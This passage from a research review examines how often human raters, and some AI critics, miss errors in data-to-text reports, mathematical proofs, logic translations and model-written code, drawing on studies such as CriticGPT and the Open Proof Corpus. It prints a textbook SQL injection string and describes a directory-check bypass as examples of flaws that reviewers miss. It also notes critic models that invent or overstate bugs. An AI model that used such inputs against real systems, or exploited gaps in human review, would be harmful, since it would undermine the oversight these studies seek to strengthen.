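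The list of errors came from the same three raters, which makes them look better at finding errors than they were. It usually left out errors that only one of them noticed, and always left out those that none of them noticed. Any two of the raters found more than 95% of the listed errors between them, largely because an error needed support from two of the three to be listed.

The raters' own marks suggest that the list of errors was incomplete. The third rater made 2,049 marks. A later check found about 1,880 of them valid, but only about 1,480 match errors on the list. Some of the other 400 valid marks must be listed errors that he marked in another way, such as two wrong numbers instead of one wrong name. Others may be real errors that only he saw.

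Planted errors avoid this problem. Thomson and colleagues put 355 into 40 reports by human sportswriters, replacing a player's name with a teammate's, changing a number by up to 30%, or turning a word into its opposite. Three raters from a pool of five checked each report, and at least two of the three found 94% of the planted errors. If each rater has the same chance p of finding any error, and they work independently, at least two of three will find a share equal to

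3p² − 2p³.

This comes to 94% when p is about 85%. The implied miss rate, about 15%, is within the range for the three raters on the longer list. The researchers chose simple errors, mainly to keep raters alert, and give no separate rates for names, numbers and words.

The basketball raters' miss rate of around 15% is far below the roughly 77% for crowd raters in Hosking and colleagues' study, who judged whether an answer contained a factual error. The basketball raters had better pay, much more time, knowledge of the sport and a table of correct figures, and their only job was to find errors. Errors were also frequent, at about one for every 14 words in the first set of reports. A rater who expects a mistake in every sentence has more reason to check them all than someone reading an answer with one wrong figure among 30 correct ones.

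Most of these results depend on very few people. Thomson and Reiter explain in *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* that the same three raters did all three rounds of the original annotation. The average number of errors stayed consistent from round to round, but the counts for each type of error varied more. The table's ranking of error types is therefore less certain than the general finding that these raters caught most errors.

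Newer systems still make this sort of mistake. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) marked 3,312 factual errors in 180 basketball summaries by two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. That is about 18 per summary, close to the older systems' rate, although the newer models worked from a different kind of input, play-by-play records. The count includes only the errors annotators found, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

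### Checking data with less time

Kasner and colleagues also asked people to mark errors in texts written from data, but under conditions closer to ordinary crowd work. Their Prolific raters spent an average of 129 seconds on a text of about 118 words, and each text cost about 50 cents to rate. The basketball raters had nearly five times as long per word, and each received $8 a report.

The qualification task was still demanding, and only 50 of 230 candidates passed. To pass, they had to match the researchers' marks on five texts with an F1 score above 0.5. The researchers, who had designed the task, averaged only 0.44 when they compared their marks with one another, so even they often disagreed about what to mark.

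Kasner and colleagues then audited 108 of the crowd raters' marks. They judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct and 31 incorrect, so more than a quarter were false alarms. Another 17 had the wrong category, and the researchers could not decide about 7. For the language models, they had sampled the same number of marks from each category, including rare ones. If they sampled the human marks the same way, the audit does not show what share of all the raters' marks were wrong.

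The study also gives weak evidence that human raters miss many errors, which an audit of their own marks cannot show. The researchers checked a sample of marks made by language models. Where they judged a model's mark correct, the human raters had marked only 51% of the same text, or 24% if the category had to match. The raters had apparently left about half of that text unmarked even though it contained a real problem. The evidence is weak because the figures seem to include a separate task in which people marked propaganda techniques in news articles. The figures also combine every kind of error, so they don't show how often raters miss wrong numbers in particular.

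### Three ways for a number to be wrong

What a rater must do to catch a wrong number depends on the kind of error. If a number was miscopied, as when a report gives a player 20 points but he scored 10, the rater only has to compare it with one entry in the table. The sportswriters made this mistake too. Thomson and colleagues found that one had credited a player with 43 minutes when he had played 34, and others seemed to have copied a figure from the neighbouring row or column.

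Raters can't look up a number that was calculated from the data, so they have to redo the calculation to check it. The basketball data gave the points for each quarter, so checking a half-time score meant adding two quarters for each team. One report said that a player had scored 37 points over two games when he had scored 33, and checking that required the previous game's statistics. Thomson and Reiter told raters not to look back more than four games, so raters could not verify a season average and were supposed to mark it as not checkable. Some raters found shortcuts. For instance, they could reject a claim that a team had won four of its last eight games if it had lost the last five.

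The remaining case is a correct number attached to the wrong thing. Thomson and Reiter give the example of a sentence that credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds when those were Solomon Hill's figures. A rater who looks for a 30 and a 6 in the game statistics will find both, and will catch the mistake only by checking whose row they are in. The instructions asked for the fewest possible corrections, so raters were supposed to mark the name as wrong and not the two numbers. Some of the name errors in the table above are therefore mistakes about who did what.

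Context errors can also connect a correct number with the wrong thing. One example reads "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Thomson and Reiter counted 51 context errors in 2021, and 50 of them involved players. In the 2020 reports, raters overlooked context errors more often than any other main category, which would fit the idea that people check a number but not what it belongs to. That set had only 19 context errors, so the idea needs better evidence.

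No study here separately measured how often raters miss numbers that were miscopied, miscalculated or attached to the wrong thing. Thomson and Reiter report that copying and calculation errors were both common, but they counted them together. Wu and Aji's minor errors included wrong numbers, but they don't specify which kinds. Dou and colleagues' "bad math" category covered mistakes that raters had to catch without looking anything up.

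Thomson and Reiter tested an automatic checker that extracted facts from each report and compared them with the table. It caught 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, but it missed a false half-time score because the table had no half-time entry. A rater who checks only what the table lists would miss that error too, which may help explain why calculated numbers might be harder to check. A wrong sum in a worked solution is different, because everything needed to check it may be on the page.

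## Do raters notice an invalid step in an argument that reads well?

An argument can fail even if every line is true. Suppose someone asks a model to prove that, for any whole number n, if n² is even, then n is even. The model writes: "Let n be even, so n = 2k for some whole number k. Then n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), which is twice a whole number. So n² is even."

The model was meant to prove that if n² is even, then n is even. Its algebra is right, but it proves the converse, that if n is even, then n² is even. This matters because the same argument works with "a multiple of 4" in place of "even", since n = 4k gives n² = 4(4k²), yet the corresponding claim is false, because 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not.

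A rater who checks this proof line by line will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, they have to notice that the proof starts by assuming the claim's conclusion. A valid proof could start from an odd number, n = 2k + 1, whose square is 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is also odd. An even square therefore can't come from an odd number.

### Steps that raters can check one at a time

People do well at finding an invalid step when each step should follow from the previous ones by a simple rule. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked raters with no special knowledge to find the first mistake in solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model. There were four kinds of problem: putting words in alphabetical order, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, and doing arithmetic in several steps. The researchers chose 300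 solutions for each kind, 255 with a wrong final answer and 45 with a correct one. At least three people judged each solution, and the majority decided.

| Task | Average number of steps | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Solutions with a marked mistake (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 0.979 | 266 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 0.998 | 260 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 0.996 | 294 |
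| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 0.984 | 238 |

This is far more agreement than in most of the studies of factual errors. The method probably helped, because raters judged each step in turn and stopped at the first wrong one. They couldn't skim to the end, and they didn't have to decide whether a later step was wrong in itself or only because of an earlier mistake. But Tyen and colleagues also chose these tasks partly because the mistakes would be unambiguous and need no expertise to find. The results therefore show what people can do when the steps are easy to check, and are only weak evidence about arguments in general.

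Raters can also agree and still be wrong. In arithmetic, an automatic check that required an exact match marked 255 answers wrong, but raters marked a mistake in only 238 solutions. For at least 17 solutions, either most of the raters missed the same error or the check rejected a right answer that was written differently.

Everyday reasoning is harder to check in this way because it depends on things the writer leaves out. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorted the errors in models' step-by-step reasoning into nine types and had expert judges label them. Errors such as faulty arithmetic and repetition occur in a particular line, but a missing step or a lack of common sense may leave no obviously wrong line to mark.

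In one example, GPT-3 was asked whether Shelley will be near the Pacific Ocean this weekend. She is from Virginia but is visiting a city with a famous market "where they throw the fish", and she goes home next Tuesday. GPT-3 answered no. Its explanation was that Virginia is on the East Coast and the Pacific is on the West Coast, that the market could be anywhere in the world, and that Shelley probably won't travel this weekend because she travels on Tuesday. The city is presumably Seattle, and if she isn't travelling this weekend, she will still be there. The last point therefore supports the opposite answer, but a rater who doesn't recognise the market has little reason to object.

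### Students and mathematicians on the same proofs

Research on mathematics teaching offers a comparison, although its participants judged arguments by students rather than models. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) showed four short arguments to eight undergraduates studying mathematics or training to teach it. Each argument was meant to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3, a claim close to the one above. Only one of the arguments was a valid proof.

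The invalid ones fail in different ways:

- **The gap.** The writer starts from n² = 3x, rewrites it as n × n = 3x, and concludes that n is a multiple of 3. Nothing in the argument justifies the last step, which amounts to the whole theorem. The same reasoning with 4 in place of 3 would lead to a false conclusion.
- **The converse.** The writer correctly starts by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3, but then writes n = 3m, which is what they were supposed to prove. The rest shows that n² is a multiple of 3. Because the opening line is right, this is harder to spot than the proof about even numbers at the start of this section.
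- **Many errors.** The writer treats odd and even squares separately, represents an odd number as 3n + 1, and makes an algebra mistake. In the odd case they conclude only that n² is a multiple of 3, which they had already assumed.

Most of the students spent a lot of time on the line with 3n + 1. Selden and Selden point out that the line has no effect on whether the argument is a proof, because the next statement was already given. A student could therefore reject the argument and get credit for a correct verdict without having found the actual error. This is a problem for any study that records only whether raters accept or reject an argument.

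In a study by Selden and Selden, eight students judged whether each of four arguments was a proof. According to Inglis and Alcock's *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, the students did no better without help than if they had guessed, which would get two of the four right on average. The estimate is rough because the study was so small, but Selden and Selden concluded that such students' ability to recognise a proof is very limited, perhaps more so than they or their teachers realise.

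Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians, with no time limit. Three of the arguments had clear mistakes, including the one that proved the converse. The mathematicians reliably rejected these three, while the undergraduates were significantly more likely to accept each of them.

The mathematicians disagreed about the other three, which included the valid proof and the argument with the gap. They split six to six on one of the additional arguments, which was about limits and the number e. Some objections concerned style. One mathematician said that the valid proof had most of the right ingredients but not in the right order. Others were more substantial, such as a complaint that the argument about e did not define the logarithm.

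In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) observed eight mathematicians as they judged proofs. All eight agreed on only two of the Seldens' four arguments, and one or two dissented on each of the others.

Inglis and Alcock suggest two explanations for the disagreement. Some mathematicians may have overlooked problems that others saw, in which case they would probably agree after talking. Or they may have had different standards for how much a writer can leave out. In the gap argument, for example, one mathematician might accept the last step because 3 is prime and it is a familiar fact that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Another might reject the step because the writer never mentions that fact and may not know it. If they differ for this reason, the first mathematician hasn't missed an error. Inglis and Alcock chose not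 to score answers as right or wrong because the validity of some of the arguments was open to dispute.

### Where readers look

Inglis and Alcock also recorded eye movements. The undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%, though both groups spent about the same total time on them (370 and 349 seconds over the six arguments). The percentages differ because the mathematicians spent roughly two minutes longer on the words. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for the unstated reason that connects one line to the next.

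This could explain why people don't notice when a proof argues for the converse of the claim. In the proof about even numbers, the formulae are all correct and the error is in the words "Let n be even". A rater who checks the algebra but skims the words would approve it. The study doesn't show that this is the cause, since a person can look at a line without understanding it, and the mathematicians also had far more knowledge, in addition to different reading habits.

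The recordings also cast some doubt on what people say about how they check arguments. Several of Weber's mathematicians said they first skim a proof to get the overall picture. But the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study had, on average, used half of their reading time before they looked at the last line, so they apparently weren't skimming first. The arguments were short, and people may read long ones differently. Still, researchers who want to know how raters check an argument probably shouldn't rely on asking them.

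### People grading proofs written by models

The largest set of human verdicts here comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges graded 5,062 proofs by six models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges were experts who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. The 1,010 problems came mostly from high-school olympiads, with some from university competitions.

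The graders marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why. They had written guidelines on which omissions were acceptable, and they could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise. They marked 43% of the proofs correct. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3.

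Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from errors that one judge had overlooked. In Inglis and Alcock's study, by contrast, different standards may have caused much of the disagreement. The difference is likely due to the grading guidelines, which Dekoninck and colleagues refined after a pilot in which four judges graded about 300 proofs, leaving less room for judges to reasonably disagree about what counts as a gap.

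Dekoninck and colleagues use the agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge gives the wrong verdict with probability p, and they work independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p of about 5%. However, the formula assumes that judges are as likely to reject a valid proof as to accept an invalid one. If nearly all the disagreements come from overlooked errors, only the invalid proofs can produce them. About 57% of the proofs were invalid, so if m is the miss rate and there are no false alarms,

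0.57 × 2m(1 − m) = 0.096

and m is about 9%. On this rough calculation, a judge approves about one invalid proof in eleven, nearly twice the rate that the 5% figure might suggest.

The true rate could be even higher, because the agreement rate doesn't reveal gaps that both judges missed. It also doesn't reveal which kinds of gap they overlooked.

For most of the project, the judges saw a summary by o4-mini that pointed out possible gaps and missing steps in each proof without giving a verdict. The researchers introduced these summaries after the judges had graded several hundred proofs. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the researchers measured how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence against bias, but it also raises some doubt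 about how much the summaries helped, because agreement would probably have risen if they had led judges to many real errors they would otherwise have missed.

The best AI judge in the study, GPT-5 taking the majority of five attempts, agreed with the human verdicts about as often as a second person did. It matched them on 90.8% of a test set of 292 proofs and on 84.0% of a separate set of university-level proofs. The human verdicts served as the reference labels, so some of GPT-5's apparent mistakes may have been mistakes by the human judges.

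### Does a correct final answer make raters lenient?

Raters can check the final answer to many problems against a key, and they may read the steps less critically once they see that the answer is right. A direct test would give two groups of raters the same solution with the same invalid step, and change only the last line so that one group sees the correct answer and the other a wrong one. None of the studies described here did this, but two offer indirect evidence.

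In the study by Tyen and colleagues, raters marked a mistake in 294 of the 300 logical deduction solutions. Only 255 of the solutions had a wrong answer, so the raters must have found fault with at least 39 of the 45 that had a correct one. In one word-sorting example, PaLM 2 dropped the word "hypochlorite" from its list near the end, then put all four words in the correct order in its final answer. The dataset still records the dropped word as a mistake. The raters clearly did not accept every solution with a correct answer, but they judged the steps in order and stopped at the first mistake, so they may have judged a solution before considering its answer.

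The other evidence comes from 112 problems in the Open Proof Corpus, taken from competitions that grade only the final answer. Dekoninck and colleagues kept only solutions with a correct answer and asked the judges whether the reasoning was valid too. Requiring a valid proof cut o3's score by almost 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 8%. Expert judges told to grade the reasoning will thus reject many solutions with correct answers. A rater who checked only the answer would approve all of these invalid proofs. The study had no matching group of solutions with wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the judges would have been stricter with those.

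Even a rater with the same standards for both kinds of solution would probably miss more errors when the answer is correct, because there is no wrong answer to show that the solution contains a mistake. A correct answer also makes one common method of checking less useful. Weber found that mathematicians sometimes test a doubtful step by trying examples. This works when the step is false, but in the gap argument the last step leads to a true conclusion, so every number the reader tries will seem to support it. The reader has to ask whether the writer has given a reason for the step, which testing examples cannot answer.

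### Errors in translations into logic

A computer can check reasoning mechanically if someone first translates it into formal logic, but the translation also needs checking, and people miss errors there too. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) audited parts of two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. GPT-4 wrote the formulas in MALLS, and the dataset's creators set aside 1,000 items that they described as human-checked. FOLIO, also partly curated by people, contains short stories with conclusions that may or may not follow from them.

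Two reviewers with mathematical training each examined half of the items and then checked the other's half.

| | FOLIO (275 items) | MALLS (100 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| of which badly formed | 29 | 3 |
| of which well formed but with the wrong meaning | 88 | 39 |
| Ambiguous English sentence | 49 | 51 |
| Ambiguous sentence and wrong formula | 37 | 19 |

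The badly formed formulas have typing mistakes, unmatched brackets or variables that refer to nothing. Software can find many of these mistakes. Most of the wrong formulas, however, are well formed but don't match the sentence's meaning. Some leave out information. One FOLIO formula, for example, leaves out a condition about wanting more educational opportunities. Others apply "all" or "some" to the wrong part of the sentence.

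One MALLS item reverses a conditional, the same mistake as in the proof about even numbers. In the sentence, a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but in the formula, a relaxing vacation must include both. Someone checking the formula would still find all the right parts in a plausible arrangement.

The 42% for MALLS is the share of approved items that were wrong, not a miss rate. The similar figure for FOLIO is partly due to the reviewers treating a story of about six sentences as one item and marking it wrong if any part was wrong. Brunello and colleagues estimate that FOLIO has about 640 sentences, so if each wrong item contains just one wrong sentence, the error rate per sentence is about 18%.

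Even without the sentences that the reviewers considered ambiguous, 80 of the remaining 226 FOLIO items (35%) and 23 of the remaining 49 MALLS items (47%) have a wrong formula, so ambiguous English doesn't explain all the errors. The reviewers' judgments are also uncertain. Before discussing their differences, they disagreed on 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items about whether the original formula was correct.

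FOLIO also labels each conclusion as true, false or unknown given the story, and the reviewers corrected 17 of the 202 labels. When they ran a logic solver on the original formulas, the result differed from the label in 18% of cases, so a mechanical check would have exposed some of the problems. It would not have caught the vacation formula, which is fine as logic and can be found wrong only by comparing it with the English sentence.

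## Which bugs get past people who review code?

Running a program shows only what it does with the inputs the reviewer thought to try, so bugs can get past review even though code seems easier to check than a proof. One question in the study by McAleese and colleagues asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". GPT-4's answer converts the requested path to its full form, then checks whether the result begins with "/safedir". The table shows how the check handles four requests.

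| Requested path | Full path | What the check does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | /safedir/notes.txt | allows it | allow it |
| /etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | refuses it | refuse it |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | refuses it | refuse it |
| /safedir_other/notes.txt | /safedir_other/notes.txt | allows it | refuse it |

A careful reviewer might try the first three paths, including the well-known ".." trick for getting out of a directory, and conclude that the function works. The fourth path gets through because the check compares characters rather than directories, and "/safedir_other" is a separate directory whose name starts with the same eight characters.

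CriticGPT, the model that McAleese and colleagues trained to critique code, caught this error. It suggested Python's commonpath function, which finds the directories that two paths share. For "/safedir/notes.txt" and "/safedir", the function returns "/safedir", but for "/safedir_other/notes.txt" and "/safedir", it returns only "/", the top of the file system.

CriticGPT also warned about symbolic links, which are directory entries that point to a file elsewhere. Switching to commonpath would not solve that problem, because it too checks only the path's text and does not follow links. A reviewer who accepted the suggested fix as written would approve code that still had a security hole.

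### Bugs planted to be hard to find

To measure how many bugs reviewers catch, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this check, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the models to find.

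Contractors from the same pool, who had a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the altered programs, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. The programs were typically short, so these reviewers had far more time than most of the crowd raters who checked facts.

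CriticGPT and the ordinary ChatGPT of the time also reviewed the programs. ChatGPT was prompted to write a critique but had no special training. Contractors compared critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them, and scored from 1 to 7 whether each one pointed out the planted bug. Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers. The contractors also preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

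CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on bugs that the same pool of contractors planted in the same way. But ChatGPT had no such training and still beat the human reviewers. The contractors also looked for bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, which should have put the models at a disadvantage. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform both models. But their reviewers were representative of the experienced contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, and the errors those contractors miss end up in its training data.

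The researchers also tested natural bugs, using programs that a contractor had already rated poorly, with a clear description of the problem. These bugs were less severe on average than the planted ones, and the human critiques were more often complete. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of comparisons, a smaller lead than on planted bugs. One reason may be that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

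This test could not include the bugs that do the most harm in training, which are natural bugs that no contractor has caught. The closest evidence comes from answers that one contractor had called flawless. Contractors with a critique marked down 24% of these answers, compared with 6% for a second reader without one. Most of the answers did not involve code, so they are weak evidence about bugs.

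### Why the human reviewers found fewer

McAleese and colleagues ranked short reviews as the main cause of the gap, ahead of missing knowledge and hard bugs. This is surprising because contractors spent so long on each program, but the researchers also found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include a given bug. A reviewer who stops after reporting one convincing problem is less likely to name the planted bug than CriticGPT, which commented on an average of four passages in its standard setting. Some of the gap may therefore exist because people stop looking or writing early, rather than because they can't find the bugs. Asking reviewers to continue after the first problem might help, but the study did not test this.

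In a separate experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a competition programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, and critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly.

The researchers suspect that the critic could not spot the bugs because it had too little computing power. They sampled many answers from ChatGPT to get correct solutions to such hard problems, but only one critique for each solution. This kind of AI help is therefore least useful for the code that reviewers most need help with, at least when the critic is no more capable than the model that wrote the code.

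### False alarms, and people working with the critic

The models' critiques also contained far more trivial complaints and invented bugs than the human ones, although CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT. In its review of the "/safedir" function, for example, CriticGPT objected that the program opened files only for reading, because someone might want to write to them. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstated how serious such issues were.

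They could adjust how much CriticGPT complained. For each program they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

r + λh,

where r is the reward model's score for the critique, h is the number of passages it criticises, and λ is a number the researchers choose. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. The researchers don't know which balance produces the best training data, because finding out would mean collecting a separate set of ratings and training a model for every setting.

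Another way to reduce false alarms is to have a person edit CriticGPT's critique. Contractors started with its comments and could keep, delete or edit them, or add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and more complete than those of people working alone. They had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's critiques but more than those of people working alone. The contractors therefore seem to have helped more by removing bad comments than by finding bugs the model had missed.

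Contractors working with CriticGPT did not remove all of its bad comments. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the CriticGPT research, acknowledges that people sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about an invented problem. Critiques that a person and CriticGPT produced together had a modest advantage over those a person produced alone, with contractors preferring them in 60% of comparisons.

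In a later post about its Codex code reviewer, OpenAI explains that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can run code and read the whole project, while most earlier attempts gave the model little more than the changed lines. With those tools, GPT-5.1-Codex found more real bugs than GPT-5, and a smaller share of its reports were false alarms. Reporting more bugs still brings more false alarms, so developers can ask the reviewer to report only the most certain problems or as many as possible.

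### Flaws that show and flaws that don't

The CriticGPT study gives no separate catch rates for different kinds of bug. An experiment with programmers, included here as a comparison group for AI raters, gives them for two security flaws. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years' professional experience, to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' vacations. The researchers wrote the change, about 140 lines long, and told participants only that the study was about improving code review.

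Everyone's version contained a flaw of the same general type, a failure to check what the user enters. In one version, the program looked up an employee by pasting the ID into a database query:

SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='…'

If someone enters `' or '1'='1` in place of an ID, the condition becomes `employeeID='' or '1'='1'`. Since `'1'` always equals `'1'`, the query returns every employee. This is SQL injection, a standard example in security textbooks.

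In the other version, the program accepted a whole number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. For instance, requesting −5 days of vacation might add five days to their allowance. Both flaws can be fixed by checking the input before using it, and reviewers had all the code they needed to find either one.

| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked number (66 reviewers) |
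|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after a warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues describe SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds (52/28 against 14/52). The share of reviewers who found the flaw differed about threefold, which is still large.

Reviewers learned from the warning that the code contained a vulnerability, but not which kind. Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection then found it, and many of them explained that they had needed a reminder to think about security. They apparently had the knowledge but had been looking for other things. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found it after the warning. SQL injection has a recognisable pattern, a query built from pasted text, but a missing check on a number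 leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. A reviewer has to imagine someone entering a negative number to find the flaw.

After seeing the answer, participants who had never found the unchecked number most often blamed a lack of attention (10 mentions) or a focus on other parts of the code (9). Only 6 mentioned a lack of knowledge or experience. But people may prefer to say they weren't paying attention than to say they didn't know, and if attention had been the main problem, the warning should have helped more of them.

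Another 8 said they had mistaken a different bug for the vulnerability. So a reviewer can find a real problem, believe the job is done, and stop before finding the more serious one. Braz and colleagues had also planted an ordinary bug, an unusual case that the program handled wrongly, to check that participants were taking the task seriously. In the first review, 76 of the 146 participants found it and 48% missed it.

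Participants who reviewed code more often, and those who said they actively considered vulnerabilities when programming, were more likely to find the security flaw in the first review. All the participants were volunteers whose only reward was a $5 donation to charity, so professionals might do better on code they are responsible for.

There is less evidence about what reviewers report in everyday work. According to Braz and colleagues, di Biase and colleagues found that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concern possible security flaws. This figure doesn't show what share of flaws reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many the reviewed code contained.

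### Wrong answers to programming questions

People often ask a chatbot to explain code as well as write it, so an answer can be wrong even if the program in it runs. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They used the free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human ones and with documentation, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

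| Kind of error | Share of incorrect answers | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | ChatGPT misunderstood the question |
| Factual | 36% | It invented a link or a feature of a library |
| Code | 28% | The example did not work or gave the wrong output |
| Terminology | 12% | It used the wrong technical term |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers had several kinds of error. One conceptual error was in an answer about a web page whose file upload area wasn't working. The fault was in the page's HTML, but ChatGPT suggested changes to file paths and server settings. Someone could check that each suggestion was sensible in itself and not notice that none addressed the question.

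Only 2% of the code errors were mistakes in syntax, which usually stop a program from running. Wrong logic accounted for 48%, and misuse of a function or library for 39%. Kabir and colleagues give the example of a loop set to run while i is both less than 0 and greater than 10. No number satisfies both conditions, so the program skips the loop without an error message. A reviewer who runs the program will notice only if they know what the loop should have done.

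Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 people, 11 of them students, to judge answers to eight of the questions. Each question had one human answer and one ChatGPT answer, and five of the ChatGPT answers were incorrect. Participants had three to eight years of programming experience. They could run code and search the web, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes each and got through about five questions on average, which left about four minutes for each pair of answers.

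The 12 participants in Kabir and colleagues' study failed to identify the incorrect answers 39% of the time. All of them copied or tested code from at least one answer, so a general refusal to check doesn't explain the misses. They often missed errors when checking required running the code in a full development environment or reading long documentation, which is hard to do in four minutes. The study doesn't break the misses down into conceptual, factual and code errors.

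When participants learned what they had missed, seven said the answer's logical explanation and thorough, readable style had convinced them. Six blamed a lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing an error. With so few participants, they would probably have detected only a very strong relationship.

The 39% is a rough estimate. Participants rated 56 ChatGPT answers, of which perhaps 35 were incorrect if people skipped questions evenly. The researchers also counted an answer as incorrect if any statement in it was wrong, while participants rated the correctness of the whole answer on a five-point scale. Some participants may have noticed a small error and still considered the answer correct. On average, they rated the human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2.

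### Rules that aren't in the code

Reviewers can't spot some bugs unless they know the business that the program serves. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test of this with AI rather than human reviewers, using Python functions that each contained one planted bug. Five of the functions had textbook mistakes, such as a leap-year calculation that ignores the rule for century years, and Claude found all five in every run.

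Another five were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. In aviation, for example, a part may need maintenance after a certain number of flight hours or a certain number of flights, whichever comes first. The faulty program waited until the part had reached both limits. With limits of 500 hours and 300 flights, it would let a part with 600 hours and 200 flights keep flying. Another function spread an insurance premium over a fixed 365 days instead of the actual number of days.

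In a follow-up with four models from three families, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. Each of these functions does what its code appears to do, so a reviewer needs a written specification or experience in the field to see the problem. Human reviewers without that knowledge would presumably miss such bugs too. That would fit the second cause in McAleese and colleagues' ranking, although their example was knowledge of programming libraries, not of aviation or insurance.

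### Newer studies of people reviewing code with AI

Models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, but their bugs still seem to follow the same broad pattern. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reviewed existing research and found that studies most often report functional bugs, where a program does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. The survey does not show which of these bugs reviewers miss, and it covers only bugs that the studies found.

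AI reviews do not necessarily help people find serious bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers read AI-written reviews. The reviews drew their attention to different parts of the code, and the developers found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. Saunders and colleagues found a similar result for summaries, where critiques mostly increased reports of minor faults.

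The result seems to conflict with the CriticGPT study, in which people wrote more complete critiques with the critic's help. A critique counted as complete if it left out no clear and severe problem, so the help did apply to serious bugs. The results may differ because ChatGPT contractors had more to gain from help than expert developers, or because CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained programs, where a serious bug is usually visible in a few lines. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant, and the requests took longer to close on average.

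Reviewers might also be more careful if they know that a model wrote the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of practising programmers as they reviewed Python files based on two popular open-source projects. Some saw certain passages labelled as AI-generated, and others saw the same passages without the label, so differences in how models and people write code could not affect the comparison. According to the paper's title, the label led reviewers to spend more time on the code but not to scrutinise it more. However, the contractors who spent 50 minutes on each of ChatGPT's short programs showed that extra time is a poor guide to how many bugs reviewers find.

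### When the tests are wrong

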